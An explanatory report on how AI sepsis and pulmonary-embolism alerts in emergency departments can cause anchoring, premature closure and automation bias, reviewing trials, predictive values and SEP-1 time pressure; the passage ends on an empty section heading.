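# Anchoring and premature diagnostic closure when AI flags sepsis or pulmonary embolism in the emergency department

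## What are anchoring and premature closure, and how could an AI flag cause them?

Anchoring and premature closure are errors in diagnostic reasoning. In anchoring, a clinician gives too much weight to early information and adjusts too little when later information points elsewhere. In premature closure, a clinician accepts a diagnosis and stops looking before checking reasonable alternatives. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, describe them as the two most common causes of faulty synthesis of diagnostic information.

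Anchoring and premature closure are far older than computers, but emergency departments now have a new source of early information in clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. Much of this software raises flags, which tell clinicians that a patient's data match a pattern of risk but do not give a diagnosis. Developers have built flags for sepsis and pulmonary embolism, which can kill quickly and resemble many other conditions.

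### Sepsis, pulmonary embolism and their look-alikes

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Treatment starts with the sepsis bundle, a timed set of actions that includes blood cultures, a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen), antibiotics and, for some patients, intravenous fluids.

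The effect of each hour's delay on sepsis deaths is less certain than is often claimed. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* repeats a popular figure, that mortality rises by about 8% with every hour before treatment. Prescott and colleagues found that observational studies link early antibiotics to fewer deaths, most consistently in septic shock, where the circulation is failing. But they rated that evidence as very low certainty, and two randomised trials, mostly in patients without shock, showed no such link. They therefore advise giving antibiotics within about an hour to patients with shock or probable sepsis. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow up to three hours to investigate other causes first.

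A pulmonary embolism is a clot, usually from a leg vein, that lodges in the arteries of the lung. It lowers the blood's oxygen and strains the right side of the heart, and a large one can kill within hours. Drugs that prevent clotting stop it from growing and make new clots less likely. The most common symptoms are breathlessness and chest pain on breathing in, but many other conditions also cause these. Fewer than 10% of the patients whom doctors evaluate for an embolism turn out to have one, according to the joint guideline of the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026).

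The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually ranked by likelihood or danger. It is long for a breathless patient with a fever. Pneumonia causes both symptoms and may be the source of sepsis. Heart failure causes breathlessness by filling the lungs with fluid. Pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, and severe drug reactions can both produce fever, a racing pulse and low blood pressure without bacteria. Mistakes are common even without software. According to Prescott and colleagues, 10–30% of patients first treated for sepsis end up with a non-infectious or non-bacterial diagnosis.

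Some tests separate these conditions well. A chest X-ray and a blood marker of cardiac strain help identify heart failure, the enzyme lipase helps identify pancreatitis, and a careful medication history helps identify drug reactions. For pulmonary embolism, a CT scan of the lung arteries with injected dye is close to decisive. Doctors choose whom to scan by combining a clinical score with D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot. A low D-dimer makes an embolism unlikely in patients who are not already at high risk, but a raised one does little to confirm it. Sepsis has no comparable test. Blood cultures are positive in only 10–20% of cases, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advise against ruling sepsis in or out on any single test and recommend that clinicians keep searching for alternative diagnoses while infection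 remains unconfirmed.

### One patient, from triage to the ward

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman with known heart failure has an undiagnosed pulmonary embolism. She has been breathless for two days, and it hurts to breathe in. Her temperature is 38.1 °C, her pulse is 112, and her oxygen level is low. Her left calf is swollen under the blanket.

At triage, a nurse decides within minutes how urgently the woman needs a doctor. Software already has her age, complaint, vital signs and past records, and *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a sepsis model that uses triage data alone. It was designed that way because staff order many blood tests only once they suspect something, so a model that needs those tests may only reflect their suspicion. Glauser, in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*,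 describes an extreme case in which developers let an algorithm treat antibiotic use as a predictor of sepsis, so it sometimes alerted staff only after a doctor had ordered the antibiotics. The woman's sepsis flag appears at triage, based on her temperature and pulse.

Blood results arrive about an hour later and the software recalculates. Her lactate is slightly high, which fits sepsis, heart failure or embolism. Imaging software can mark a suspected clot on a CT of the lung arteries, but only if someone has ordered that CT, and her doctor has ordered a plain chest X-ray. When she moves to a ward, the flag stays in her electronic record.

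To judge how much weight to give a flag, a doctor needs its positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. This differs from sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2, a simple points score based mainly on vital signs, had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6% for sepsis, but a positive predictive value of 6.5%.

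Those three figures imply that about 172 of every 10,000 patients had sepsis. The score would correctly flag 126 of them, but it would also flag about 1,808 of the 9,828 patients without sepsis, so only 126 of 1,934 flags (about 6.5%) would be correct. If one patient in ten had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 31%. The probability that a flagged patient has sepsis therefore depends on how common sepsis is among the patients screened, as well as on the software.

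### How the reasoning can fail

The woman's doctor sees the sepsis flag before he sees her, so he starts out believing that sepsis is likely. Her nearly clear X-ray and sharp pain should shift that belief a lot, but he shifts it only a little. This is anchoring, and it can happen without AI. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) lists triage labels, preliminary test results and a colleague's first impression among the documented anchors. In US Veterans Affairs emergency departments, for instance, doctors tested less for pulmonary embolism when heart failure was mentioned at triage.

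Martínez and Martínez separate anchoring from confirmation bias, in which a clinician looks for evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis and discounts other evidence. A flag that names a disease could cause either, and most experiments with written cases cannot distinguish between them.

Premature closure means the doctor stops looking too soon, as when he writes "sepsis, probably chest" and moves to the next cubicle without examining the woman's leg. Anchoring means he gives the first clue too much weight. He could have anchored on sepsis and still examined the leg. The Wells score, a common points system for suspected embolism, shows the combined effect of the two errors. It gives 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, 3 for signs of a clot in the leg, and 3 if the doctor thinks embolism is more likely than the alternatives. The woman scores 7.5, which is high risk, if the doctor finds the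 signs in her leg and thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis. She scores 1.5, which is low risk, if he doesn't examine the leg and thinks sepsis is more likely.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe closure directly. They gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, with a striking but misleading detail at the beginning, at the end or not at all. On a scale where 1 is fully correct, mean accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came last and 0.11 when it came first. Students read faster only when the detail came first, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49, as though they had less left to find out. They conclude that closure results from misplaced confidence in an early hypothesis and is not a bias in its own right. However, the students had been told to work quickly and trust their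 first impressions, and faster reading could also reflect confirmation bias. The study involved no software, so the parallel with a flag at triage is an inference.

In diagnostic momentum, a tentative label becomes an accepted diagnosis as it passes from one member of staff to the next. The emergency doctor may have meant "possible sepsis", but the ward doctor reads "sepsis" and the night team continues the antibiotics. In *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, Kshatri (2026) blames the handover, not the working diagnosis, which emergency staff cannot do without. He proposes handing over the main alternatives and the degree of doubt along with the label. For this patient, that might be "treating as possible sepsis, embolism not excluded, calf not yet examined".

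Prescott and colleagues use "diagnostic momentum" approvingly, for the head start that a warning from the ambulance gives the hospital. The same process can help or harm, depending on whether the label is right. Even a correct label can hide a second problem. In *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026) describe a patient with sepsis whose team blames persistently low oxygen on worsening lung injury, when the cause is an embolism or too much fluid.

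Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated suggestion, so unlike the others, it requires a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research. The US Food and Drug Administration has its own definition, which matters for regulation. An error of commission means following wrong advice. The doctor would have made this error if he had examined the leg and suspected a clot, but treated for sepsis alone because the screen showed a sepsis flag. This differs from anchoring because he would have formed his own view and then given it up. An error of omission means failing to act because no advice came. *Deciding with the machine* sketches a novice nurse who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system has flagged nothing. In the woman's case, staff might take the lack of an embolism warning as reassurance, even if the department has no software that looks for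 embolism.

### Five kinds of output

The table lists five ways software can present the same suspected diagnosis to staff, from least to most assertive.

| Kind of output | What it asserts | The sepsis warning in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number, for the reader to interpret | "Sepsis risk: 62 out of 100" |
| Flag | The data match a pattern of risk | "Vital signs match a sepsis risk pattern" |
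| List of possibilities | Several conditions could explain the picture | "Possible causes: sepsis, pulmonary embolism, heart failure, drug reaction" |
| Diagnostic statement | What the patient has | "Sepsis" |
| Directive | What staff should do | "Start the sepsis bundle" |

A "consider" prompt is similar to the flag. It is a request to think about or check for a condition, and it leaves the diagnosis open: "Consider sepsis. Is there a source of infection?" The list of possibilities is different because it shows alternatives beside the leading diagnosis. *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* supports such lists by arguing that the main reason a diagnosis is missed is that nobody thought of it.

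How staff interpret an AI flag depends on the response it triggers as well as its wording. Many hospitals run a "code sepsis" protocol, in which a positive screen, sometimes from an automated algorithm, brings a team to the bedside to speed up diagnosis and treatment. The alert may be worded as a modest flag, but staff who see a team arrive with antibiotics have in effect been told to treat the patient for sepsis.

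A warning is useful only if busy staff notice it early and give it weight, but early, conspicuous, credible information is also likely to anchor their judgment. Making the warning less conspicuous has its own drawback, because staff may then overlook it when it is right. Conspicuous alerts can be ignored too. An emergency physician told Glauser that closing the pop-ups in a patient's record is "like a sword fight", and staff who dismiss alerts by reflex (alert fatigue) will dismiss the true ones as well. Martínez and Martínez point out that an anchor can also help, since an accurate base rate offered as a starting point can improve a doctor's estimate. Whether a warning does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is right and what staff do when it is wrong.

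### How widely hospitals use these tools

The available surveys count hospitals or health systems, not emergency departments. ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here includes tools that forecast missed appointments. Healthcare Dive reports that, in the same data, 86% of hospitals in larger health systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. In a 2026 market-research survey of 120 US health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), 75% used at least one AI application of any kind.

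In a survey of 43 health systems described in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*, 90% had at least partly deployed AI for imaging. Many had adopted risk tools, such as those for early sepsis detection, but only 38% reported high success with them. Use is even less consistent within emergency departments, where individual doctors turn to AI according to their own tolerance for risk, as one of them told Glauser. Prescott and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis, but they make no recommendation on using AI for screening and call for studies that compare the tools.

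## Do AI sepsis alerts help staff recognise sepsis sooner, and how much does an alert tell them?

In two randomised trials in emergency departments, sepsis alerts modestly shortened the wait for antibiotics. Larger non-randomised studies also report fewer deaths, but they cannot show that the alerts were the reason. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 emergency-care studies of machine-learning alerts, and only three measured how patients were treated or how they fared after a hospital started using the software.

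### TREWS: quick answers against slow ones

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) has the most official backing. Johns Hopkins University developed it, Bayesian Health sells it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), which relied on a Johns Hopkins news release, TREWS detects sepsis 2 to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods and has reduced deaths by nearly 20%.

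The main published evidence comes from five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, calls this an adjusted association and not proof that the alert caused the difference.

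His caution is justified, because every patient in that comparison had an alert. The study compared quick responses with slow ones, and doctors do not respond at random. Suppose 1,000 patients have textbook sepsis and 10% die, while another 1,000 have vague symptoms and 20% die. Suppose also that doctors promptly confirm 80% of the textbook alerts and 40% of the vague ones, and that their speed does not affect survival. Mortality will still be 13.3% among patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed and 17.5% among the rest, a gap of 4.2 points.

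Researchers can adjust for recorded factors such as age, vital signs and other illnesses, but not for how sick the patient looked to the doctor or how busy the shift was. The bias could also make a real benefit look smaller, if doctors respond fastest to alerts for the patients who look sickest.

### COMPOSER: one period against another

COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, estimates every hour a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the patient's data look unlike anything in its training set, it returns "indeterminate" and sends no alert, which reduces false alarms. When a nurse opens the chart, the alert appears with the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately.

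*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,217 patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments, 5,065 in the 705 days before the prediction model's launch and 1,152 in the 145 days after. After launch, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with 11.4% forecast by a statistical model fitted to the earlier period. The estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths. Full compliance with the sepsis bundle was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

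The 1.9-point reduction is the difference between observed and forecast mortality. Mortality before launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points. The forecast was higher than the past average because it allowed for season, patient mix, COVID-19 and underlying trends, and the five months after launch ran from December to April, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. This adjustment is sensible, but it makes the result depend on the forecast being right. The effect of anything else that changed that winter would be attributed to COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues knew of no other improvement project at the time, but both departments used the alert, so they had no department without it for comparison. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although bundle compliance rose at both.

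The definition of a case can also bias a before-and-after study. In this study, a patient counted as septic only if they had signs of organ dysfunction and staff had drawn blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics. An alert encourages staff to draw cultures and give antibiotics. If that adds milder cases to the count, the death rate falls even if the alert saves no lives.

The published counts do not rule out this possibility. The two departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before launch and 7.9 after, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. More winter infections could also explain this pattern. The typical severity of illness at diagnosis did not change, which is evidence against a large increase in mild cases.

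The nurses' answers show again why responses to an alert are a poor measure of its effect. After adjustment, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse said she would notify a doctor than when she closed the alert without answering. Boussina and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the lower mortality. But patients whose nurse answered "no infection suspected" also received antibiotics about 13 hours sooner than those whose nurse gave no answer, a difference just short of statistical significance. An alert is very unlikely to have sped up treatment after the nurse rejected it, so much of the gap probably reflects differences between the patients, or between the shifts on which they arrived.

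### What the randomised trials found

Patients who get a quick response to an alert can differ from those who don't, and randomisation keeps this from skewing the comparison. At MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised emergency patients to standard care with or without a visible sepsis flag. The flag came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into Epic's widely used electronic records. The software also ran for the control group, but the hospital silenced those alerts and kept only their timestamps, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The trial could therefore compare patients who had all triggered the software, 285 with a visible flag and 313 without.

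The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients with the flag spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for those without it. Use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ between the groups. Hospital mortality and length of stay did not differ significantly, according to Hospital Healthcare.

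This is the best evidence from an emergency department, but it does not separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist who also responded to it. According to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, when the software flagged a patient, a message also went to an emergency pharmacist, who reviewed the chart, spoke to the doctor and, if they suspected sepsis, helped to speed up the tests and drugs. A pharmacist doing this could shorten the wait for antibiotics even without AI. The trial also ended early because the hospital judged the workflow effective, according to Epic's director of nursing in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Trials that stop early for success tend to overstate the benefit.

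The other emergency-department trial, in a Thai hospital, randomised clusters of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care (Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya, *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*). Among patients with sepsis, 68.4% in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% in the control group. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff were already giving antibiotics quickly, so an alert could save little time.

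The largest trial, SCREEN, was on hospital wards and did not test AI (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). Staff received a "possible sepsis alert" when a patient had two of the three signs in a simple rule called qSOFA: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. The trial included 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. All 45 wards began with the alerts hidden from staff, and every two months five wards, in random order, began to show them.

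Adjusted mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), but the raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive-care trials, points out that the benefit appears only after statistical adjustment. Wards switched to visible alerts in random order, but alert periods still fell later than silent ones, and the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Patients in the alert group were about twice as likely to have COVID-19 on admission (11.8% against 5.2%), and more of them had weakened immune systems. The alerts may well have held mortality steady while patients got sicker, but the evidence for this depends almost entirely on the adjustment.

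In SCREEN, alerts changed staff behaviour. Within 12 hours of an alert, staff ordered intravenous fluids for 14.4% of patients when the alert was visible and 6.8% when it was hidden. They also ordered more lactate tests when they could see the alert. *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, was slightly more common in the alert group.

### Why the pooled results disagree

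Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. Alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91), shorter hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But only one study, the MetroHealth trial, was randomised. Ten studies used non-electronic alerts, such as a triage checklist or an announcement to the department. Most studies also combined the alert with a treatment protocol.

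The electronic alerts had a risk ratio of 0.78 and the other alerts 0.86, and only the electronic result was statistically significant. The two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so these results do not show that electronic alerts work better. Kim and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the results on time to antibiotics, so studies with disappointing results may be missing from the literature.

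An earlier analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, found a larger benefit, with a relative risk of 0.71 across 36 studies in emergency departments, wards and intensive care. It used the pooled result of 30 non-randomised studies as the starting point for interpreting six randomised trials. If confounding inflated the benefit in those 30 studies, the benefit in the final figure would be partly inflated too.

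*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) included only randomised trials, seven in all, with 3,409 septic patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, close to Kim and colleagues' figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with either a large benefit or a modest harm. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes (0.08 hours) sooner, which was also not statistically significant. The search ended in June 2024, before the SCREEN results appeared.

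Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that guidelines should reconsider recommending sepsis screening, but the 2026 international guideline kept its strong recommendation. Both positions are defensible on this evidence, since seven small trials could easily miss a 10% or 15% reduction in deaths. In emergency departments, the evidence that alerts save time is stronger than the evidence that they reduce deaths, though the time saved ranges from a few minutes to about 40.

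### What a single alert is worth

An alert system can benefit a hospital on average even if most of its alerts are wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 emergency patients (5%) have sepsis, software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% would correctly flag 40 of them and wrongly flag about 143 patients without sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | about 142 | about 182 |
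| No alert | 10 | about 808 | about 818 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 40 out of 182, so an alert raises the probability of sepsis from 5% to about 22%. That is a good reason to examine the patient, but not to stop looking for other causes. Without an alert, the probability falls to about 1.2%, but the system misses ten of the 50 septic patients.

These invented figures are close to those of working systems. Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER to a sensitivity of 80%, at which earlier work had found a positive predictive value of 20.1%. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports better figures for TREWS, with a sensitivity of 82% across 469,419 hospital encounters and clinicians confirming sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. However, those clinicians had just read an alert suggesting sepsis, and if some of them anchored on it, the 38%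 is too high. After feedback from clinicians, the developers had also made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which should make alerts more accurate but later.

The number of false alerts affects whether staff read the true ones. COMPOSER produced about 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses left 5.9% of them unanswered. By contrast, staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

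Positive predictive value still overstates how much an alert tells staff, because it counts patients whose sepsis they had already recognised. Suppose doctors were already treating 20 of the 40 correctly flagged patients. Of the other 162 alerts, only 20, or about 12%, would identify a septic patient staff didn't already know about. Kshatri recommends that departments track the proportion of sepsis cases that the software flags before clinicians suspect them. Few of the studies above report this proportion, although it comes closest to measuring whether staff recognise sepsis sooner.

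### When the alert repeats the clinician's own suspicion

A model that takes clinicians' orders as inputs may only reflect their suspicion of sepsis. This looks like predictive accuracy in a retrospective test, because patients for whom doctors order cultures and antibiotics often turn out to have sepsis.

The University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model for this problem, using the scores it had already produced for about 77,000 adults in its hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers took a patient who developed sepsis and one who never did, and calculated how often the model had given the septic patient the higher score. A coin toss would achieve 50%. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives the results for three sets of scores:

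| Scores included | How often the septic patient had the higher score |
|---|---|
| Scores from the whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% |

These figures measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, not the share of septic patients it detected, although the university's announcement describes the 87% as if it were that share. A model can rank patients well and still miss many septic ones at the alert threshold a hospital chooses.

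The researchers suspect that performance dropped from 87% to 53% because the model relies on data that reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. But septic patients also become visibly sicker over time, so even a model that used only vital signs would do worse on early data. The study cannot fully separate these explanations. The distinction makes little practical difference to a doctor, because either way the model provided almost no useful information before the doctor thought of ordering a culture.

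The MetroHealth trial tested the same model and found that patients received antibiotics sooner. In an earlier study, also by Michigan researchers, the model missed many patients with sepsis and produced many alerts. Tarabichi told Contagion that the earlier study measured how well the model performs, while his trial tested whether physicians do better when they have it. The trial's result is compatible with the 53% figure if the flag and the pharmacist sped up treatment for patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, without helping staff recognise it sooner. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because it measured the time to antibiotics and not the time to suspicion.

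Epic revised the model in 2022, partly to make it less dependent on antibiotic orders. The MetroHealth trial ran in 2019, so it tested the original version. Researchers could test whether the Michigan criticism applies to the new version by repeating the 53% comparison using only scores from before the first culture order. Better performance over a whole hospital stay would not settle that question.

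### Counting the same evidence twice

An echoed suspicion is most misleading when the doctor takes it for a second opinion. The likelihood ratio shows by how much. It is the rate of alerts among patients with sepsis divided by the rate among patients without it. For the software in the example above, that is 80% divided by 15%, or 5.3. To update a probability, the doctor converts it to odds and multiplies:

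odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

Suppose the doctor treating the breathless woman from the previous section puts her chance of sepsis at 20%. Those are odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 5.3 gives odds of 1.33, or a probability of 57%, which makes sepsis the leading diagnosis.

That calculation is valid only if the alert is independent of the reasons for the doctor's 20% estimate. Suppose he orders blood cultures because he suspects sepsis, and the order triggers the alert. Raising his estimate to 57% would then count his suspicion twice. The relevant likelihood ratio comes from comparing patients who all had cultures ordered. If the model flags 90% of those with sepsis and 80% of those without, the ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125, and the probability rises from 20% to only 22%.

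Most real alerts fall in between. The woman's flag appeared at triage, before any orders, so it could not have reflected them. But it was based on her temperature and pulse, which her doctor also used to arrive at 20%, so his estimate already includes part of the 5.3. The alert adds something only to the extent that the software weighs those readings better than he does or uses information he overlooked.

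A sepsis alert can seem more convincing as more staff act on it. For example, a flag at triage prompts a doctor to order cultures and start antibiotics, and those orders raise the risk score. A colleague on the ward then sees a high score, cultures and antibiotics, which look like three separate reasons to think the patient has sepsis, although all three may come from one temperature and one pulse reading.

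### Predicting sepsis from triage data alone

In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) warn about the opposite case, in which the doctor does not suspect sepsis. No one orders a lactate test, so the software has no abnormal result to use and gives a low risk score. The doctor is reassured by the score and delays testing even longer. They call this an "awareness deadlock" and argue that the software would then be worse than having none. This is a theoretical risk that they did not observe in patients.

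The way some models handle missing tests makes this risk plausible. Prasad and colleagues cite an emergency-department model that entered a lactate of −9,999 whenever nobody had measured it, because extreme values improved its performance. Their own training sample shows why this works, since staff had ordered a lactate test for 99% of the patients with sepsis and 49% of those without. A rule that flagged everyone with a lactate order would therefore have caught nearly all the septic patients without using any results, but it would not have helped a doctor who had not yet thought of sepsis.

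One set of models used only information available for almost every patient at triage. The simplest used age, sex and vital signs. On the same ranking measure as in the Michigan study, it scored 77% in patients it had not been trained on, compared with 63% for qSOFA. A second model scored 83% by adding whether the patient had a major long-term illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions that staff could ask at triage. In later patients from four hospitals, it scored between 78% and 83%. Reviewers answered the questions afterwards from the triage notes, so the results don't show how well busy nurses would answer them.

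At a threshold suited to screening, the second model had an average sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 67% and a positive predictive value of 52%. The predictive value was this high only because the researchers had deliberately included many septic patients, about a third of the later sample at the main hospital. In a department where 5% of patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 11%, or about eight false alerts for every true one.

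This model has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, less than half that of the software in the worked example, so an alert would raise a 20% suspicion to at most 37%. But none of that rise could come from the doctor's own orders, so it is more trustworthy than a larger rise from a model that uses them. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a model limited to vital signs and demographics is best used to prompt a next step, with messages such as "consider recheck of vital signs within the next hour".

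## What happens when a sepsis alert is wrong and a whole team acts on it?

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to follow an instruction prompted by a sepsis flag. His account appeared a few years later, in February 2026, in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to put the woman in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with so much fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway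 because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one person's account. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and described AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) uses "reportedly" in its summary and gives no exact date. Scientific American does not give the woman's final diagnosis, but dialysis catheters are a common route for bacteria into the blood, so she may well have had sepsis. If she did, the flag correctly identified the disease, and the mistake was treating it as an order for fluids.

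### From a flag to a settled diagnosis

A flag for the wrong disease can lead to treatment just as quickly. The table shows what happens to the hypothetical woman from the first section, who has an undiagnosed pulmonary embolism and was flagged for sepsis at triage. An order set is a prepared group of orders that a doctor can sign together.

| Step | Who could reopen the question | What discourages it |
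|---|---|---|
| Alert: the flag appears | The triage nurse | She has a few minutes per patient and has not seen the swollen leg |
| Nurse's call: she tells the doctor about a "sepsis alert" | The doctor, by asking what set it off | The phrase is quicker to say than the readings behind it |
| Protocol: the charge nurse starts "code sepsis" | The bedside nurse | The charge nurse outranks him, and a timer is running |
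| Order set: the doctor signs the sepsis orders | The doctor, or the pharmacist who checks the antibiotics | The list has no test for a clot, so looking for one takes extra work |
| Chart entry: "sepsis, probably chest" | Anyone who reads the notes | The entry leaves out the doctor's doubts |
| Handover: the ward takes over | The ward doctor | Antibiotics are already running, and stopping them feels riskier than continuing |

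Hospitals can add checks before a whole team acts on an alert. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a San Diego system that sends alerts to emergency nurses, who can pass them on to doctors. The software sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence.

Other hospitals add staff to make sure someone acts on an alert. In *TJU DART Phase II Pilot* (2023), five emergency departments combined automated alerts with remote consultation and nurse navigators on duty around the clock. The study measured how often patients with sepsis received the care required by SEP-1, a US quality measure. That outcome could not show what happened to patients the software flagged wrongly.

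### Timers and payment

SEP-1, a sepsis treatment measure, is a major source of time pressure in US hospitals. It was set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, and requires broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis, according to *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis*. A hospital that misses one step fails the whole measure. CMS at first paid hospitals for reporting their results, but in 2023 it added the measure to a programme that ties payment to performance (Smith and Leibowitz, 2026, *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality*).

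SEP-1's three-hour clock can start before anyone suspects sepsis, so it can leave staff less time than the three hours the international guideline allows for investigating possible sepsis without shock. If staff take an hour to recognise the first signs, they have two hours left to investigate and treat.

A doctor can stop the process. An interviewee in Relias Media's *Certain Patients Might Meet Criteria, Still Do Not Receive Formal Sepsis Diagnosis* said emergency physicians can write "Patient does not have severe sepsis" and explain what else accounts for the abnormal results, such as long-standing kidney disease. But this takes time and confidence early in the visit, when the doctor has the least information. Lesnick, who reviewed an overtreatment study for other emergency physicians, wrote that because of "the intense pressure exerted by CMS", his practice would not change.

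HospiMedica's *AI system enables real time sepsis quality assessment and improves adherence* reports that researchers in San Diego have tested language models that check emergency records for SEP-1 compliance, a job that can take human reviewers months. Clinicians could then learn of a missed step while they still remember the patient, which may make the pressure to comply more immediate. Unless someone also checks whether the patient had sepsis, the feedback will reward giving the bundle but not a justified decision to withhold it.

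Some evidence supports such rules. CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements* cites studies that link large quality programmes and state regulations, including New York's, with fewer hospital deaths. The evidence for SEP-1 itself is weaker. Smith and Leibowitz describe a systematic review that searched the literature up to November 2024 and found only low-quality evidence on whether the measure reduces deaths. The Infectious Diseases Society of America asked for changes to the measure in a position paper (Rhee, Chiotos and colleagues, 2020). The society has since recommended retiring it, partly because SEP-1 may lead staff to treat conditions that only resemble sepsis.

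### How often there is no bacterial infection

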